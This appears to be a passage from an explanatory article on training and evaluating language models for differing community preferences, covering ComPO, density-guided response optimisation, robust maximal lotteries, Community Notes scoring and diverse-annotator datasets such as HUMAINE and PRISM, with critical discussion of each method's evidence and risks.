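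If everyone has to get the same answer, B pleases more people. But the pooled label doesn't show that there are two groups, which a developer would need to know to give them different answers. A model that always predicts B matches 55% of the votes, while a model that is given each voter's group can match 69% by predicting A for the larger group and B for the smaller one.

The pooled winner also depends on who votes. Even if nobody changed their mind, the answers would tie if the smaller group made up 20% of voters instead of 30%, and A would win if it made up less than 20%.

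### Who casts the votes

Nobody outside Reddit can tell which users voted because, as Kumar and colleagues note, the site provides only vote totals, not individual votes. Stanford warns that Reddit's users skew male and Western, but this may not be true of those who vote.

Arenas publish little about who their voters are. LMArena's July 2025 release contains no demographic details, so *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* grouped voters by the language of their prompts. Among 37,109 votes on 23 models in the four most common languages, 71% came with English prompts, 13% with Polish, 10% with Russian and 7% with Chinese. Polish speakers are obviously not the second-largest group of chatbot users worldwide, so these voters are not a representative sample of those users.

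The paper found that voters in different languages sometimes preferred different models. Voters favoured Claude Opus 4 over Gemini 2.0 Flash on English prompts, but favoured Gemini on Polish, Russian and Chinese prompts. This pair showed the most extreme difference of 253 possible pairs, and the comparison used only 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese, so chance could easily explain it. Even a reliable difference would be ambiguous, because Polish speakers may have the same tastes as everyone else and one of the models may just write worse Polish.

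Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, criticise arenas for relying on votes from whoever visits. For their comparison, HUMAINE, they recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant talked to two anonymous models for at least three turns and then judged them on five questions. The researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruited samples are better.

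Preferences differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Some of these differences are bound to be noise, because many of the 28 models had nearly equal scores. But the groups were of similar size, so noise should have affected the rankings by ethnicity and politics about as much as those by age, and it probably can't explain the whole difference.

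If an arena's visitors are mostly young, its leaderboard will favour models that young people like. Petrova and colleagues correct for this kind of imbalance by weighting each group's preferences by its share of the census population. This makes the pool more representative, but it still produces one winner for everybody.

### Telling the model which community is asking

The simplest way to avoid pooling is to give the model the community's name. Kumar and colleagues trained ComPO on their ComPRed pairs with the subreddit's name in front of each post, so the model could learn, for example, that r/AskHistorians expects sources and r/history doesn't insist on them.

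The ComPO study first trained two preference models based on Llama 2, one with subreddit names and one without. It then used DPO to train two text generators, again with and without the names, and asked GPT-4 which generator's answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit. Finally, it gave the ComPO generator the name of a random subreddit on the same broad subject and compared those answers with the ones generated under the right name.

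| Subject | Preference accuracy, no name | Preference accuracy, with name | ComPO's wins against the generator without names | Wrong name's wins against the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |

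The community's name improved the preference model's accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, far less than the 14 points in the invented example. One reason may be that the post often reveals the community, as when someone asks how to retire at 40. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to guess the subreddit from the post. They found that ComPO's advantage was smaller when the subreddit was easier to guess, but the effect, though statistically significant, was tiny.

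The data may also contain less disagreement between communities than the idea of community-specific preferences suggests. Each pair comes from one thread in one subreddit, so the dataset doesn't systematically show two communities voting on the same two answers. The model has to learn how communities differ by using their votes on different questions.

The wrong-name test is the better evidence that the generator learned something about particular communities. If every name had helped equally, the win rates would have been close to 50%. They were below 50% for every subject and lowest for politics, where one would expect the name to matter most.

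It is harder to tell how much the names improved the answers. GPT-4 also compared both generators with a third, trained only to imitate the preferred comments. ComPO's win rate against this third generator was only 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points higher than that of the generator without names. With gaps that small, the two would normally be almost evenly matched, yet ComPO won 55% to 62% of their direct comparisons. The difference may affect GPT-4's judgments only when the two answers are side by side.

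Annotators also preferred ComPO, though not by much, choosing its answer 46.5% of the time and the other generator's 37.1%, with ties making up the rest. ComPO did best in r/Conservative, where it led by 50.6% to 27.6%, and the results for history were mixed. Kumar and colleagues couldn't recruit enough members of each community, so they looked for people who resembled the members. Of these, 58% used the subreddit at least occasionally, and newcomers browsed it for five to ten minutes first.

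Excluding ties, ComPO won about 56% of these judgements. The 717 judgements covered only 239 questions, so the margin of error is between 4 and 7 points. Part of the lead may also be unrelated to communities, because 18.8% of the other generator's answers were marked as gibberish or repetitive by at least one annotator, compared with 14.2% of ComPO's.

### Inferring norms without votes

Some communities have no usable votes, and asking annotators to judge their posts can be a bad idea. In an eating-disorder support group, for example, outsiders may misread what is appropriate, and members may find the task distressing. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) propose learning instead from the text that a community does not remove.

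Their method has four steps:

1. Convert every accepted post and reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. For a new prompt, find the 150 most similar earlier prompts.
3. Score each candidate answer by how closely it resembles the replies to those prompts.
4. Treat the higher-scoring candidate as the chosen response and the lower-scoring one as rejected, then train a generator with DPO as usual.

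The score in the third step is a density. If $x$ is the candidate's embedding, $x_j$ is the embedding of an earlier reply and $k$ is the number of replies, it is

$$\text{density}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\lVert x - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how near counts as near. An identical reply adds 1 to the sum, a reply at a distance of $2\sigma$ adds 0.14, and a distant one adds almost nothing. A candidate scores well if the community has often written something like it in similar situations.

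Gerard and Volkova tested whether density is related to preference by trying to predict the winners of SHP pairs without vote labels. They compared their results with those of the larger SteamSHP model, which was trained on the votes.

| Subreddit | Density | SteamSHP | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 71% | 75% | 395 |
| r/askbaking | 60% | 65% | 1,544 |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 72% | 2,563 |
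| r/askhistorians | 72% | 74% | 164 |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% | 1,836 |
| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 80% | 188 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% | 1,987 |

Density beat guessing everywhere, and it usually did better when the score ratio was large. Comparing each candidate with random replies from the whole subreddit worked less well, so what the community accepts in similar situations matters. But the r/askhistorians result, which looks nearly as good as SteamSHP's, has an error margin of about 7 points. The comparison also lacks a baseline that always picks the longer answer. If detailed replies are typical of r/askhistorians, the density scores could reflect length.

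Gerard and Volkova then used the method on eating-disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and on Russian-language VKontakte communities that document a conflict. AI judges compared text from the resulting generators with text from generators trained only to imitate the same communities' posts. The density-trained generators won 53.8% of comparisons for Reddit, 57.6% for the forums, 56.9% for Twitter and 55.3% for VKontakte. The AI judges' preferences correlated strongly with those of human experts who had rated 200 examples.

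The judges looked for relevance and authenticity, meaning whether a reply sounded like the community. Neither criterion measures whether the reply would be good for the reader. A reply that encourages someone to skip meals could sound authentic in some eating-disorder groups, and a generator that imitated such a group better would be more dangerous.

Gerard and Volkova state that acceptance isn't endorsement. A post may survive because no moderator saw it, or because the people who objected to it have left. On some platforms the method treats replies as a sign of acceptance, though people often reply because they disagree. Because density favours typical answers, an unusual but excellent one is at a disadvantage, and anyone who floods a community with similar posts can shift what counts as normal. They advise against using the method across a whole platform, and recommend human supervision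 for small, polarised or harmful communities. Given its modest gains over imitation, the method looks more useful for studying a community's norms than for building a chatbot for it.

### Combining groups without a single ranking

Developers who compare finished chatbots can keep the pool but count its votes differently. A *maximal lottery* gives each option a probability, chosen so that no single option beats a random draw from the lottery on average. The nine volunteers in the OpenAssistant example preferred A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4. Their maximal lottery picks A with probability 5/9, B with probability 1/9 and C with probability 3/9. A draw from this lottery wins half the votes on average against any of the three options, if we count an option drawn against itself as half a win. Ranking the options A, B, C would override the five volunteers who preferred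 C to A, but the lottery can still take their preference into account.

But a maximal lottery doesn't help the two groups at the start of this section, because B beats A in the pool and so the lottery picks B every time. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* identifies this weakness and proposes *robust lotteries*, which maximise the worst result that any group could get.

In the two-group example, always choosing B guarantees a win rate of only 40%, because B beats A 40% of the time in the larger group. Always choosing A guarantees only 10%. The best guarantee is 42%, which comes from choosing A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. The larger group therefore gets its preferred answer one time in five. The rule protects whichever group stands to lose most, which here is the small group with the strong preference. Whether that is fair is a question of values. The random choice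 also doesn't depend on who is asking, so it will sometimes give A to the people who dislike it most.

The paper tested the idea on arena votes grouped by language and on HUMAINE votes grouped by ethnicity or politics. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate of the worst-served group and modestly lowered it for the best-served groups. On the arena data, the ordinary lottery put most of its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the most cautious robust version spread it over four models. The HUMAINE test left out age, although disagreement was greatest between age groups, so it may understate the benefit.

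The result is a shortlist of models, which suits a company deciding which ones to offer. It doesn't train a model to write anything.

### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. This system, Community Notes, shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core, which predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$:

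$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates. The product $f_u \cdot f_n$ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint, which the program infers from past ratings. The remaining approval goes into $i_n$, the note's helpfulness score.

Suppose 80% of raters lean one way, with $f_u = 1$, and 20% lean the other way, with $f_u = -1$. A partisan note gets an average rating of 0.9 from the large group and 0.1 from the small one, and a neutral note gets 0.7 from both. Averaging all the ratings puts the partisan note ahead by 0.74 to 0.70. If we ignore $\mu$, $i_u$ and the formula's penalty for large values, the partisan note gets $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0.4$, while the neutral note gets $i_n = 0.7$ and $f_n = 0$. Ranking by $i_n$ therefore puts the neutral note first, and would do so even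 if the large group made up 95% of raters.

Li and colleagues propose using this score to train a generator. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a new note, and the helpfulness score calculated from those predictions would be the reward. They present the idea without training results, and warn that a generator might learn to write bland notes that offend nobody or persuasive notes that are wrong.

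Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested AI-written notes on X. They gave the models instructions but didn't train them on the ratings. Between November 2025 and January 2026 they published 1,614 AI notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using ratings from 42,521 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher, so the AI notes gained approval on the left and in the middle without losing it on the right. Raters were also more likely to mark the AI notes as unnecessary, often because the models had corrected a joke.

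X has since trained a version of its Grok model on Community Notes data. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that their AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful in June 2026. That is impressive for a system that human raters can veto. But the writer also uses an ordinary Grok model, filters that reject weak drafts, and a program that deletes notes after bad early ratings, so the 52% doesn't show how much the training contributed. X could measure that more cleanly by submitting a note from each Grok model on a random 10% of posts and comparing the notes.

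A dataset builder can't apply the formula to most forum or arena data because it requires records of how the same person rated many different texts, which neither Reddit nor LMArena's 2025 release provides. The formula also works best where a neutral answer exists. Two political camps may both accept a correction to a false statistic, but there may be no answer about abortion that both would call helpful.

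### Recruiting people who differ

All of these methods estimate differences in preference from votes collected for another purpose. The alternative is to recruit a varied group and record who they are, as HUMAINE did. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links each participant's ratings to a survey of their background and values. Community Alignment, released in 2025 by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, covers five countries.

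| Dataset | Who took part | What it records about them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComPRed | Reddit voters | Subreddit | 1.37 million training pairs |
| Arena, July 2025 | Anonymous visitors | Prompt language | About 140,000 votes |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 recruits in the US and UK | Age, ethnicity, politics and country | 119,890 judgements, five per comparison |
| PRISM | 1,500 recruits from 75 countries | Background and stated values | 8,011 conversations |
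| Community Alignment | Recruits in five countries | Country and demographic details | Nearly 200,000 comparisons |

HUMAINE's participants earned £9 an hour and typically took 15 minutes per comparison, so its roughly 24,000 comparisons cost about £54,000 in pay, before the platform's fees. Recruiting them cost much less than a typical annotation contract, though far more than downloading a forum's archive.

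Groups shrink quickly when a developer combines traits. Three age groups, four ethnic groups and three political groups make 36 combinations in the US alone. To handle this, Petrova and colleagues estimate a separate adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group and add them together. This method would miss a preference found only among, say, young Republicans.

A dataset also needs varied answers as well as varied voters. The Community Alignment team found that the answers of 21 language models varied much less than people's preferences did. If two answers are nearly identical, votes on them can't show that one group wants practical steps and another wants reassurance. The team therefore deliberately generated answers that differed from one another. Forum comments already vary because different people wrote them.

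### Echo chambers

Kumar and colleagues raise the main objection to their own method, that a model giving each community what it upvotes may repeat the community's stereotypes and tell its members only what they already believe. It could also reveal sensitive things about people, since a subreddit's name can be a good clue to someone's politics or sexuality.

Labeling preferences by community also pools people who disagree. ComPO treats each subreddit as if its members agreed, so a conservative who dissents from most of r/Conservative is outvoted there, as the larger group was at the start of this section. A person may also visit a forum because they want to hear from people unlike themselves.

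A model that isn't given a community's name still has default leanings, and it brings them to every community it answers. Kumar and colleagues cite research finding that language models tend to lean liberal and reflect men's voices more than women's. They suggest this is why ComPO did well in r/Conservative and r/AskWomen.

The objection is much weaker for taste than for facts. Nobody is harmed if a model gives bakers weights in grams and historians a list of sources. But a community's votes can't make a false claim about vaccines true, and a model shouldn't repeat it just because the people asking would upvote it. A developer could train on community votes for tone, length and emphasis while checking factual claims separately. It would also help to let users see which community the model has assumed they belong to and turn that assumption off.
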